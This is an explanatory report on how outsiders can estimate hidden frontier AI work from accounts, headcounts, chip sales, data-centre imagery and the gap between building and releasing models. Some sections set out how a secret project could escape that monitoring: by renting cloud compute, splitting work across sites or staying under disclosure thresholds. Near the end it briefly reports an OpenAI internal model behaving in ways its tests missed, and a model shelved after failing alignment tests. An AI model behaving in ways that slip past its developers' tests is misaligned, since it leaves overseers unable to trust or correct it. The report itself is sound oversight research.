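US accounting rules can allow a company to avoid reporting its AI laboratory separately. They define a segment as a part of the business that can earn revenue, has its own financial figures, and has results that the company's top decision-maker regularly reviews when allocating resources. A laboratory that serves the whole company and sells nothing itself need not be a segment. A company generally has to report a segment only if it makes up at least 10 per cent of revenue, profit or assets. Since 2024, companies have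 had to disclose the main expenses of each reported segment, but they do not have to break them down by project.

A company can reveal more about a research effort when it reports that effort as a separate segment. Meta does this for Reality Labs, which makes headsets and smart glasses and lost $16.1 billion in 2023. Meta's work on large AI models belongs mostly to its other segment, which includes Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and earns advertising profits far larger than the cost of the research.

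Alphabet comes closest to reporting its frontier AI spending separately. In 2023 it moved DeepMind from its Other Bets segment to "Alphabet-level activities", a category for costs that it does not charge to any segment. The category includes shared AI research and the development of general AI models. It lost $9.2 billion that year, of which about $3.9 billion came from redundancies and office closures. The remaining $5 billion or so paid for shared AI research, philanthropy and some legal and financial staff. Alphabet may have spent more than this on AI research, because the category included only some of it.

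### Data centres and research booked elsewhere

Capital spending, which is spending on long-lasting assets such as data centres, is an even poorer measure of research. Companies in the US survey spent $910 billion on such assets in the United States in 2023 but attributed only $38 billion of it to research. Information companies, presumably including Alphabet and Meta, accounted for $7.8 billion of that $38 billion, while Alphabet and Meta alone had about $60 billion of capital spending worldwide that year. Counting all of their new data centres as AI research would therefore greatly overstate how much they spend on it.

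The $7.8 billion figure may be too low. A company that buys chips for its cloud business and later lends some of them to its researchers might never classify the purchase as research. The survey, like company accounts, also counts the cost of research equipment only as it depreciates, so the figure does not yet include most of the cost of newly bought machines.

Some spending on AI research is not listed as research expense in company accounts. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and records its share of OpenAI's losses under other income and expense. In the quarter to September 2025, this reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion. Adding that loss to Microsoft's research spending would count some of OpenAI's costs twice.

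Companies also acquire researchers through licensing deals and investments. In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license technology from the startup Character.AI, whose founders and some of their colleagues then joined Google. In 2025 Meta invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive to lead Meta's AI work. Part of each payment in effect bought a research team, but neither company had to record that part as research expense, as it would a researcher's salary. Reported research expense therefore omits some of what companies spend on AI, and it also includes a great deal of spending on other things.

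### What Google DeepMind's UK accounts show

British law makes some limited information about Alphabet's AI research public. DeepMind Technologies Limited, the London company that Google bought in 2014, must file annual accounts at Companies House even though it belongs to a much larger group. The accounts give its revenue, costs and number of employees.

DeepMind's revenue comes almost entirely from other Alphabet companies, which pay it for research. That revenue rose from £266 million in 2019 to £826 million in 2020, turning a loss of £477 million into a profit of £44 million, while costs rose only from £717 million to £780 million. Revenue grew mostly because Alphabet paid more for the work, not because DeepMind did much more of it, so costs are a much better guide to the scale of the research than revenue or profit.

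Heninger and Kidd (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, quote a warning that such internal payments can be "completely arbitrary". They found no usable public figures for the money that DeepMind receives from its parent, Alphabet. DeepMind's UK accounts do give some partial figures, such as £1.1 billion of debt to Alphabet that it no longer had to repay after 2019. But that debt reflects support given over several earlier years, so it does not show the research budget for any single year.

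DeepMind's costs in 2020 were £780 million (about $1 billion), less than 4 per cent of Alphabet's research expense that year. That figure understated Alphabet's AI research because Google Brain was a separate group in the United States. The accounts became less representative in 2023, when Google merged the two groups to form Google DeepMind. The UK company's headcount excludes staff employed by other Alphabet companies.

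The cost of computing power is the largest uncertainty. Google owns the data centres, and an outsider cannot tell from the UK company's total costs how much computing it pays for, or at what price. If Google charges little or nothing, the company's research costs will seem to be mainly salaries. At MiniMax and Z.ai, research compute cost two to three times as much as staff, which suggests that the computing costs missing from the UK company's accounts could exceed the costs the accounts include.

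### Headcounts as a rough check

Headcount is an independent indicator of a laboratory's size. Heninger and Kidd estimated that in autumn 2025 OpenAI had about 7,400 employees, DeepMind 6,700 and Anthropic 2,300. They combined figures from the companies and the press with estimates from market research firms such as RocketReach and LeadIQ. These firms may count LinkedIn profiles or survey companies, but they do not always publish their methods.

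Since the end of 2023, market research figures for OpenAI have been about twice those in the press. Heninger and Kidd do not know why, and note that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, has cautioned against the higher numbers. Counts based on LinkedIn profiles could be too high if they include contractors or former employees. One weakness of the DeepMind figure is that half of its data points came from a single source.

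Dates are another source of error. Some sources give only the year of an estimate, and Heninger and Kidd assigned those figures to 1 July. They found that a different date could change a company's annual growth factor by as much as 0.4, for example from 2.0 to 2.4. In a company that doubles every year, a headcount six months out of date is about 30 per cent too low.

A headcount provides a rough check on whether a spending estimate is plausible. If each of DeepMind's 6,700 people cost $500,000 a year (an invented figure), the total would be about $3.4 billion. Halving the headcount, to allow for an error as large as the disagreement over OpenAI, would give $1.7 billion. Either amount is a small fraction of Alphabet's research expense, which was already $45 billion in 2023. But the calculation leaves out the cost of computing power and counts lawyers and office managers along with researchers.

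Headcounts also depend on knowing which laboratory someone works for. An engineer assigned to an unannounced project at Apple or Amazon will normally appear on LinkedIn only as an employee of that company. Tracking career moves can help find a new startup but is much less likely to reveal a transfer between teams within the same company.

### Three secret projects and how they came to light

Apple's attempt to build a car is one of the best-documented cases of a very large project that a company revealed almost nothing about. The press began reporting on it in early 2015, and in 2017 Apple obtained a permit to test self-driving cars on public roads in California. Its scale became clearer in July 2018, when US prosecutors charged a former Apple engineer with stealing trade secrets. The court filing reportedly said that about 5,000 of Apple's more than 135,000 employees knew about the project,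 and that about 2,700 of them were "core employees" with access to its databases.

Apple reported a single research figure of $14.2 billion for that year. If the 2,700 core employees had cost $400,000 each (again an invented figure), their total cost would have been about $1.1 billion, or nearly 8 per cent of Apple's research spending. Apple abandoned the car in 2024, and the New York Times put the total cost at more than $10 billion over about a decade, which also averages roughly $1 billion a year. Most of that money must have been included in Apple's audited research totals, where no reader could have identified it.

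Google's self-driving car was an AI project from the start. The company began work in early 2009 and said nothing publicly until 9 October 2010, when the New York Times reported on the project and Google confirmed it in a blog post. By then the cars had driven about 140,000 miles, much of it on public roads in California. The project stayed unannounced even though anyone in traffic could have seen the cars and their conspicuous sensors, whereas passers-by cannot see software that runs only in a company's own data centre.

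In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was developing two large AI models, one for images and video, code-named Mango, and one for text, code-named Avocado. The plans had come up in an internal question-and-answer session with staff. Meta's work on frontier AI was already well known, since the company had spent the summer hiring famous researchers at great expense. The leak revealed the two specific models and the plan to release them in the first half of 2026.

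These projects became public through a criminal case, newspaper reports and staff who talked, not through the companies' accounts. They are probably easier to find than most, because cars need road tests and thousands of people at Meta could have heard about the models. A team of 30 that tries a new training method for six months and then gives up would cost a company like Alphabet a tiny fraction of its research budget, and few people outside the team would have reason to mention it.

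## Estimates from chips, power and data centres

A small team can work unnoticed in almost any large company, but frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips as well as people. Few companies design these chips, and according to Stanford HAI one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost all the leading ones. Outsiders can therefore estimate how much computing power the world has bought and subtract what the known AI developers use:

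remainder = chips sold − chips retired − chips not yet installed − chips used by known developers

Any large secret project outside those developers has to run on the remaining chips, so the remainder is an upper limit on the size of such projects, not an estimate of it. The limit does not apply to internal projects at OpenAI or Google, because those run on chips that the calculation has already subtracted. They are limited only by how many chips the company has.

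### Counting the chips

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, seldom says how many it has sold. Epoch AI estimates sales from the AI computing revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter. It divides this revenue among the types of chip using the company's comments to investors, then divides each part by an estimated average price.

Outsiders got one good chance to check the result when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed the company's shipments up to October 2025. Excluding sales to China, Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. These figures are close, but a Blackwell chip has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100, so the undercount of 460,000 Blackwell chips equals more than a million H100s, roughly the computing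 power Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

The estimates for other designers are weaker. Google does not disclose how many of its own chips, called TPUs, it has made. Epoch AI infers the number from Google's payments to Broadcom, which helps design the chips and arranges their manufacture, and from an estimate of what each chip costs. The least certain figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* are for Amazon's Trainium chips. The count leaves out gaming chips, which some AI developers use, so it slightly understates what a determined group could obtain.

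Chips differ greatly in speed, so adding them up requires a common unit. Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent, which compares each chip's maximum rate of 8-bit arithmetic with that of an H100. Google's TPUv7, for example, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). The unit ignores memory and the connections between chips, which matter a lot for some work. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold.

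By the end of 2025, companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Stanford HAI puts global capacity at 17.1 million. The difference between these estimates is larger than any single AI developer's fleet.

Retired chips have little effect on estimates of total computing capacity because most of that capacity is in recently sold chips. Epoch AI thinks a chip probably lasts three to six years, so most chips retired so far would have been sold before 2023. If capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year, as Stanford HAI reports, chips sold before 2023 made up only about 3 per cent of the total at the end of 2025 (1 / 3.3³).

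Chips waiting to be installed matter far more. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to get delivered hardware working, though by late 2025 it needed only weeks. Nvidia may also record a sale before a cloud company receives the chips, for example when it sells them to a server manufacturer. If the delay between sale and use is one quarter, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, compared with about 12 million if it is two quarters.

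### Subtracting the known developers

The largest AI developers rent most of their chips or share them with a parent company, so estimates need to count the chips they use rather than the chips they own. Subtracting both Microsoft's chips and OpenAI's use of them, for example, would count the same chips twice. The estimates for the first four developers below come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and the xAI estimate comes from Epoch AI's earlier article.

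| Developer | Millions of H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | Power capacity disclosed by OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | Power capacity estimated by OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
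| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 | Not given | Mainly its two data centres in Memphis |

The figure for OpenAI is the most reliable. The company disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimated how many chips this could power from the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gave 1.64 million, very close to the estimate from capacity. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

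The main number, 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. OpenAI is a competitor and has an interest in the answer. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was about 42 per cent of OpenAI's, although its power capacity was supposedly about three-quarters as large. This may be because its chips were cheaper or because it added most of them late in the year.

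Epoch AI based its estimate for DeepMind on Google's total computing power, which it put at about 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation. Google says that about half of its AI computing power goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind's models used 35 per cent of the cloud half and that DeepMind used 57 per cent of the other half, which together make 46 per cent of the total. In its documentation, Epoch AI describes the corresponding guess for Meta, just over 50 per cent, as rough and "vibe-sy".

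Epoch AI concluded in an earlier article that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the world total, since OpenAI's 1.7 million is 11 per cent of a total of 16 million and 14 per cent of a total of 12 million. Epoch AI also concluded that the five developers together probably used less than half. This is not certain, because their figures in the table add up to about 6.2 million, which is 39 per cent of the higher total but 51 per cent of the lower one.

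The remainder is therefore about 10 million H100-equivalents if chips take one quarter to install, and about 6 million if they take two. If every estimate in the table were at the top or bottom of its range, the remainder could be from 3 to 12 million, though they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

### What the rest of the chips are doing

Some of the remainder belongs to Google and Meta. Both companies use enormous amounts of computing power to run the AI that chooses which posts, videos and advertisements people see. Meta's systems make trillions of recommendations a day. Google also rents chips to other companies. On Epoch AI's figures, the two companies had up to 2.7 million H100-equivalents in operation beyond what their AI laboratories used, including chips that Google rented to Anthropic.

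Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the total, or about a million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. These companies include several well-known AI developers, which are counted in the remainder only because Epoch AI has so far concentrated on American developers. Microsoft also ran OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that are probably not in OpenAI's total. Including those chips may increase OpenAI's total by up to a quarter, or about 400,000 H100-equivalents.

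Together these uses could make up about 4 million, which leaves at least 2 million to 6 million unaccounted for. Epoch AI suggests that much of the rest went to smaller developers of language models, to companies running models that anyone can download, and to AI for images, sound, biology and robotics. It does not know how much Microsoft and Amazon used to develop large models of their own.

A large remainder would exist even if there were no secret laboratories, so it is not evidence of them. Cloud companies rent chips to thousands of customers and have no reason to publish a list of them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so outsiders know who owns most of the chips, but they are much less sure who uses them. Even for ownership, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a "significant minority"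 of the chips to a category called "Other".

The ceiling is also rising. OpenAI has been roughly quadrupling its computing power every year, while the world total has been tripling. If all five developers quadrupled their computing power in 2026 and the world total tripled from 16 million to 48 million, the developers' share would rise from 39 to about 51 per cent, but the amount held by everyone else would still grow from about 10 million to 23 million. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

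### How much one hidden training run would need

Adapting Denain and Wu's cost formula gives the number of chips needed to finish a training run in a given time:

chips = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × seconds)

The largest run for which there is a public estimate is that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Our World in Data, which publishes charts based on Epoch AI's database. An H100 can do at most 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. Suppose the chips average 30 per cent of that speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip then does about 4.6 × 10²¹ operations, and the run needs about 204,000 of them. The table compares this with a run of 10²⁶ operations, using the two values for the remainder at the end of 2025:

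| | 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents needed for 90 days | 204,000 | 22,000 |
| Share of a remainder of 10 million | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Share of a remainder of 6 million | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Power for the computers | 215 megawatts | 23 megawatts |
| Rent at $2 per chip-hour | $880 million | $94 million |

Training often uses 16-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does at half its 8-bit speed. Assuming 16-bit arithmetic would double every figure in the table, but even the larger run would be no more than 7 per cent of the remainder.

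A developer starting from nothing would need compute for more than the final training run. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs took only about a tenth of research compute. If a hidden developer's final run took the same share, a project with a run as large as GPT-6 Astra's would need about 500,000 H100-equivalents for a year, or 5 to 8 per cent of the remainder. A project with a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 53,000, or less than 1 per cent.

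The remainder could therefore supply at least a dozen hidden programmes on the scale of the larger run. Chip accounting can rule out a secret fleet much bigger than those of all the known laboratories combined, but not a secret competitor to one of them.

Money is a tighter limit. At $2 per chip-hour, a year of the larger programme would cost almost $9 billion, more than the $6.2 billion in funding first reported for Prometheus, Bezos's startup. The smaller programme would cost a little under $1 billion, which several of the new AI startups could afford. They would also need researchers who know how to use the chips well.

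### Finding the buildings

The large data centres that house AI chips are easy to see from above. Epoch AI looks for new sites in satellite images, company announcements, news reports, social media and other organisations' databases. It then uses commercial satellite images, permits and the company's own statements to estimate each site's power supply, number of chips and cost.

Cooling equipment is especially useful for estimating a data centre's power use because computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. An analyst can measure the cooling units in an image, work out how much heat they could remove, and so estimate how much power the computers can draw. The analyst can then check the estimate against permits for gas turbines or electrical connections. According to TechSpot, Epoch AI used land-use maps, turbine permits and images of cooling equipment to study Meta's Prometheus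 data centre in Ohio, which is unrelated to Bezos's company, and estimated that the site drew about 691 megawatts and had cost $18 billion.

Estimating a data centre's computing power from its electrical power requires knowing which chips it contains. An H100 uses about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the server and other equipment. A Blackwell chip uses about 2.1 kilowatts but does 2.5 times as much computation. A site with 100 megawatts for its computers could therefore hold 69,000 H100s, or enough Blackwells to match 121,000 H100s. Outsiders usually have to infer the type of chip from who owns the site and what was on sale when the building opened.

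Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large sites in the United States, which held about 15 per cent of the AI computing power that chip companies had delivered worldwide. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent of global AI computing power. Much of the rest is probably in smaller or older data centres, or in sites that Epoch AI has not yet studied, so it is not necessarily hidden.

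The 44 per cent figure also does not show how well the method would find a site that someone was trying to hide. Epoch AI mostly learns of sites because a company, a journalist or a member of the public has mentioned them. Its coverage of sites that nobody mentions could be much lower, and no list of such sites exists to check it against.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that permits and company publications are not enough alone and that satellite images provide an independent check on them. The study draws on Epoch AI's project, to which the study's author contributed, so it does not independently test Epoch AI's results.

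Images are particularly helpful where public records are scarce. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Whether a large site can stay hidden

A single site for the larger training run in the example would be difficult to conceal. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a data centre of about that size, with 237 megawatts for its computers and an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents. The data centre cost about $9 billion. Building one like it takes land, a large power supply and many construction workers. A company could try to disguise the site as a factory or a warehouse, but it would have to explain the cooling equipment and electricity use.

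The purpose of the building would be much easier to conceal. A 215-megawatt site is less than a third the size of Meta's Prometheus, and the size of the largest AI data centre has been doubling every ten months. A new site would look like another ordinary investment by a cloud company.

Spreading the work over several sites would make it even less conspicuous. Ten sites of about 22 megawatts could supply the same power, although chips training one model together must constantly exchange data, which is slower and more difficult over long distances. Experiments are easier to spread out than a final run because many of them are independent of each other. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need only about 23 megawatts in total. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres of all kinds in the United States, so anyone searching for one AI site of that size would have to check many buildings.

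Renting computing power is probably the simplest way to hide AI development, because the customer has no building to conceal. Accelerated Understanding, the physics startup, developed its model on clusters belonging to partners it would not name, so overhead images of those data centres could not have identified the company.

Cloud companies' accounts can reveal very large customers. In the first quarter of 2026, two customers provided 45 and 20 per cent of CoreWeave's $2 billion revenue, and no other customer provided more than 10 per cent. Epoch AI concluded from this that the two were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, and that Meta, which had signed a large contract, was paying CoreWeave no more than about $800 million a year.

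A customer could have paid CoreWeave almost $200 million that quarter without reaching the 10 per cent line and appearing separately. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent about 46,000 H100s for the whole quarter, twice as many as the smaller training run needs. A customer could rent far more by dividing its work among several cloud companies.

Outsiders would be more likely to hear of such a customer from its investors or from staff at the cloud companies than to find it through chip counts or satellite images.

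### What the chips are used for

The most serious limit of this evidence is that a building and its power supply do not show whether the chips are training a model, running experiments or answering customers' questions. Epoch AI defines an AI data centre by its location, owner or operator, and hardware, and notes that such sites may do all three kinds of work. Satellite images would not show chips being switched from one kind of work to another.

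A data centre's user can change without any visible sign. For example, SpaceX contracted to give Anthropic all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If the contract had stayed secret, an analyst relying on images would still have attributed that computing power to xAI. Epoch AI names DeepMind as the user of Google's Omaha site but marks this as "speculative".

This limit matters most for internal projects. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about half of its computing budget on research and development in 2025, or about 900,000 H100-equivalents. This is more than four times what the larger training run in the example would need. A secret project the size of that run inside OpenAI would not change the company's power capacity, its total number of chips or the appearance of its data centres.

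Only the developers can say how they divide their computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing this division as one of three measures, and gives first figures for Anthropic. It also says the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measures from within. Until evaluators do so, readers have to trust the company's own figures.

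### Anthropic's correction of outside estimates

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, a threshold in some AI laws. These included models that set new records, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning, and many of the models used considerably less.

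Kaplan attributes this to rapid improvements in training methods, which can make estimates based on test scores too high. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet performed almost equally well after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Yet the finished models scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Anyone who attributed the higher scores to more pretraining would have overestimated how much pretraining the later models had.

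The correction also shows that the errors in estimates for different Claude models are not independent. The true figures have apparently tended to fall in the lower part of Epoch AI's margins of error. An average over many models would be fairly accurate if some estimates were too high and others too low, but averaging does not help when most are too high for the same reason.

A revision by the forum commenter Vladimir Nesov shows how such an error can arise. In the discussion of backslashN's post, Nesov had earlier guessed that Anthropic trained the first Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing power. After Kaplan's statement, he halved the number of chips to about 25,000. His estimate of the operations fell by more than half, because he now assumed that Anthropic had used 16-bit arithmetic, in which each chip does half as many operations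 a second. He also assumed a smaller model and less training data for its size. His earlier assumptions had seemed reasonable, and outsiders still can't check the new ones.

Kaplan's statement changes the likely division of Anthropic's computing power but not the estimated total, which comes from the company's power capacity rather than its models. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 22,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, or about 2 per cent of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so the true share may be closer to 5 per cent. Anthropic must have used nearly all the rest for customers, experiments and other models. If outsiders overestimated the training runs they could connect with a product, they probably underestimated the share of computing power they could not see.

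A lower computing requirement also makes hidden projects easier. Another commenter on backslashN's post concluded that they would need less computing power than was assumed in the design of one proposed international agreement. Nesov was more cautious, pointing out that Kaplan was speaking of most Claude models, not all, and that the largest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. A hidden developer would also need training methods as good as Anthropic's, which Anthropic has not published.

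## Models and results revealed after the fact

Chip counts and satellite images can't show which models a company has built. Companies sometimes reveal this themselves when they announce a model or result they already had, and the dates then show how far the hidden work was ahead of public knowledge. An analyst needs to know when the work first left evidence, when the company first spoke about it publicly, and when the public could use it.

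The lag in this table runs from the first evidence of a model to its public release. It covers both the period when the work is secret, apart from any leaks, and the period after the company announces the model but before people can use it. The lag is a minimum, because work begins before it leaves any evidence.

| Model or result | First evidence that it existed | First public statement by the company | Public release | Lag |
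|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | About August 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Q*, later Strawberry, released as o1 (OpenAI) | November 2023 | 12 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Mathematics olympiad model (OpenAI) | July 2025 | July 2025 | Date unknown; unreleased on 28 August 2025 | More than 1 month |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | About March 2026 | April 2026 | 9 June 2026, through Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class | About 3 months |
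| Model behind the unit distance result (OpenAI) | By May 2026 | 20 May 2026 | Date unknown; unreleased on 22 July 2026 | More than 2 months |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | By September 2026 | September 2026 | Shelved | No release |
| Cryptographic weaknesses (Anthropic and OpenAI) | "In recent months" | 5 December 2026 | Methods and models withheld | Unknown |

### OpenAI's early models

Buck's post *How useful is the information you get*, written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the end of GPT-4's pretraining about seven months before its release. This fits the six months of internal availability reported in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, since a model usually needs more training after pretraining before staff can make much use of it.

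The history of o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, is better documented. It begins with Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), in which an unnamed source said that a model from a project called Q* could solve mathematical problems at the level of grade-school students. Reuters could not verify this, and OpenAI declined to comment. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a summit that the company had pushed forward the frontier of discovery "just in the last couple weeks". He did not name the project, but if he meant Q*, the breakthrough came only shortly before the press heard of it.

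*OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (Axios, 2024) reported that OpenAI's Q* project had been renamed Strawberry by July 2024. OpenAI released it as o1 on 12 September, and Noam Brown, one of its researchers, confirmed that o1 and Strawberry were the same, according to *OpenAI launches new series of AI models with 'reasoning' abilities* (Sriram, Paul and Tong, 2024). The link between Q* and Strawberry, however, depends on press reports.

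The ten-month lag overstates how long OpenAI had a model as good as o1. Q* was doing grade-school mathematics in 2023, whereas o1 scored 83 per cent on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous model, scored 13 per cent. According to Axios, OpenAI's leaders told staff in July 2024 that its systems were still at the first level of its internal scale and "on the cusp" of the second. For much of those ten months, OpenAI was hiding a promising line of research rather than a finished model.

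### The olympiad model

In July 2025, OpenAI's Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems in that year's olympiad. Three former medallists had graded each proof, and the model's score of 35 out of 42 was enough for a gold medal. Wei added, in the announcement quoted by Willison, that OpenAI would release GPT-5 soon but did not plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability "for several months".

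The secrecy lasted only days, since the olympiad had just taken place, but the model's release date is unclear. Jerry Tworek, another OpenAI researcher, thought the model might come out by the end of the year, which would have made the lag about five months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). He later promised a different, improved model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*. The public may therefore never have received the model that won the medal, only its successors, and outsiders can't say exactly when one of those matched it.

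Even specialists can confuse an unreleased model with a public one. Field and colleagues describe the medal-winning model as a version of GPT-5 and date the result to August, although Wei had announced the result in July and had carefully distinguished the model from GPT-5.

### The cases of 2026

Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview about a month after its staff began using the model, according to Buck. The company cited the model's hacking ability and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. Buck understood at the time that Anthropic had no plans to release it. But Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June, two months after announcing the restrictions.

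When a company releases a model in stages, the lag depends on which stage counts as the release. For Mythos Preview, the lag is about one month if measured to when selected organisations got access, and about three if measured to when the public got a comparable model. In some fields it may have continued past June, because Fable 5 launched with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in phases, beginning with businesses that could use it to fix their own vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

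The unit distance problem concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's accepted 1946 conjecture about the answer. The company had not trained the model specifically for mathematics. It did not say when the model found the proof, but outside mathematicians had already checked it and written a companion paper, which suggests that the result was at least a few weeks old.

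The model was still confined to internal use two months later. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused even that use after the model behaved in ways its earlier tests had missed, then restored limited access. OpenAI partly attributed the problem to the same persistence that let it work on difficult tasks for so long.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but never did. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the model. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so some of the work on the shelved model may still have reached the public.

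The cryptographic findings are the most recent and least open case. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government, which referred to the discoveries in an announcement on 2 December. They are withholding their methods and the "exact discovery timelines", so outsiders cannot calculate how long the findings were kept secret.

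Anthropic had been much more open about earlier findings. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, describes two attacks that the company's researchers found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other is a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, whereas the December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now. Companies may therefore give the fewest details about their most consequential results, which would make it hardest to tell when those results were obtained.

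### The median lag and its biases

Only GPT-4, o1 and Mythos Preview have usable start and end dates for measuring the lag. Their lags are about seven, ten and three months, so the median is seven. But if o1's lag is measured from July 2024, when OpenAI's leaders thought they were close to the next level, it falls to about two months and the median falls to three.

The lags for the olympiad and unit distance models are incomplete. The median lag of the five cases would be about three months if the public got equivalent models soon after the last dates in the table, and ten months if the public had to wait more than ten months for both.

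Most of the starting dates are uncertain too. The date for GPT-4 is an outsider's estimate, and the date for Mythos Preview comes from counting back about a month from its announcement. The first press report of Q* gives only the latest date the project could have begun.

The lags in the table fall from seven and ten months for the early models to three for Mythos Preview, but companies may not be disclosing models sooner. As with stealth startups, the recent cases with the longest lags have not yet been revealed, so the table would show short lags for 2026 even if companies were hiding their models for as long as before.

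The table can't include work that nobody ever reveals. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* points out that a company may use a model internally and never release it. OpenAI's accounts suggest that it has spent money on such models but don't identify the models. Even GPT-6.1 Astra might have been missing from the table if OpenAI had not planned to release it and the press had not learned that the release was called off.

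In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models, according to Acharya and Delaney. Many of these were presumably versions of one another, and some may have been of little interest. Still, there were several times as many of them as there are cases in the table, which suggests that many models may be missing from it.

Companies are also more likely to announce successes than failures. Buck thinks OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders that training models on long tasks by reinforcement learning would not be enough to produce massive gains. Knowing this could have saved a competitor a great deal of money, but a company has little reason to publicize a disappointing result.

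Secret work can also stay unrecorded when somebody else publishes the same method. The Chinchilla scaling laws describe how to balance the size of a model against the amount of training data. According to Buck, people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew these laws before DeepMind published them. After that, the other two companies had no reason to announce that they had already known them, so anyone searching announcements would credit DeepMind with the discovery and miss the secret work elsewhere.

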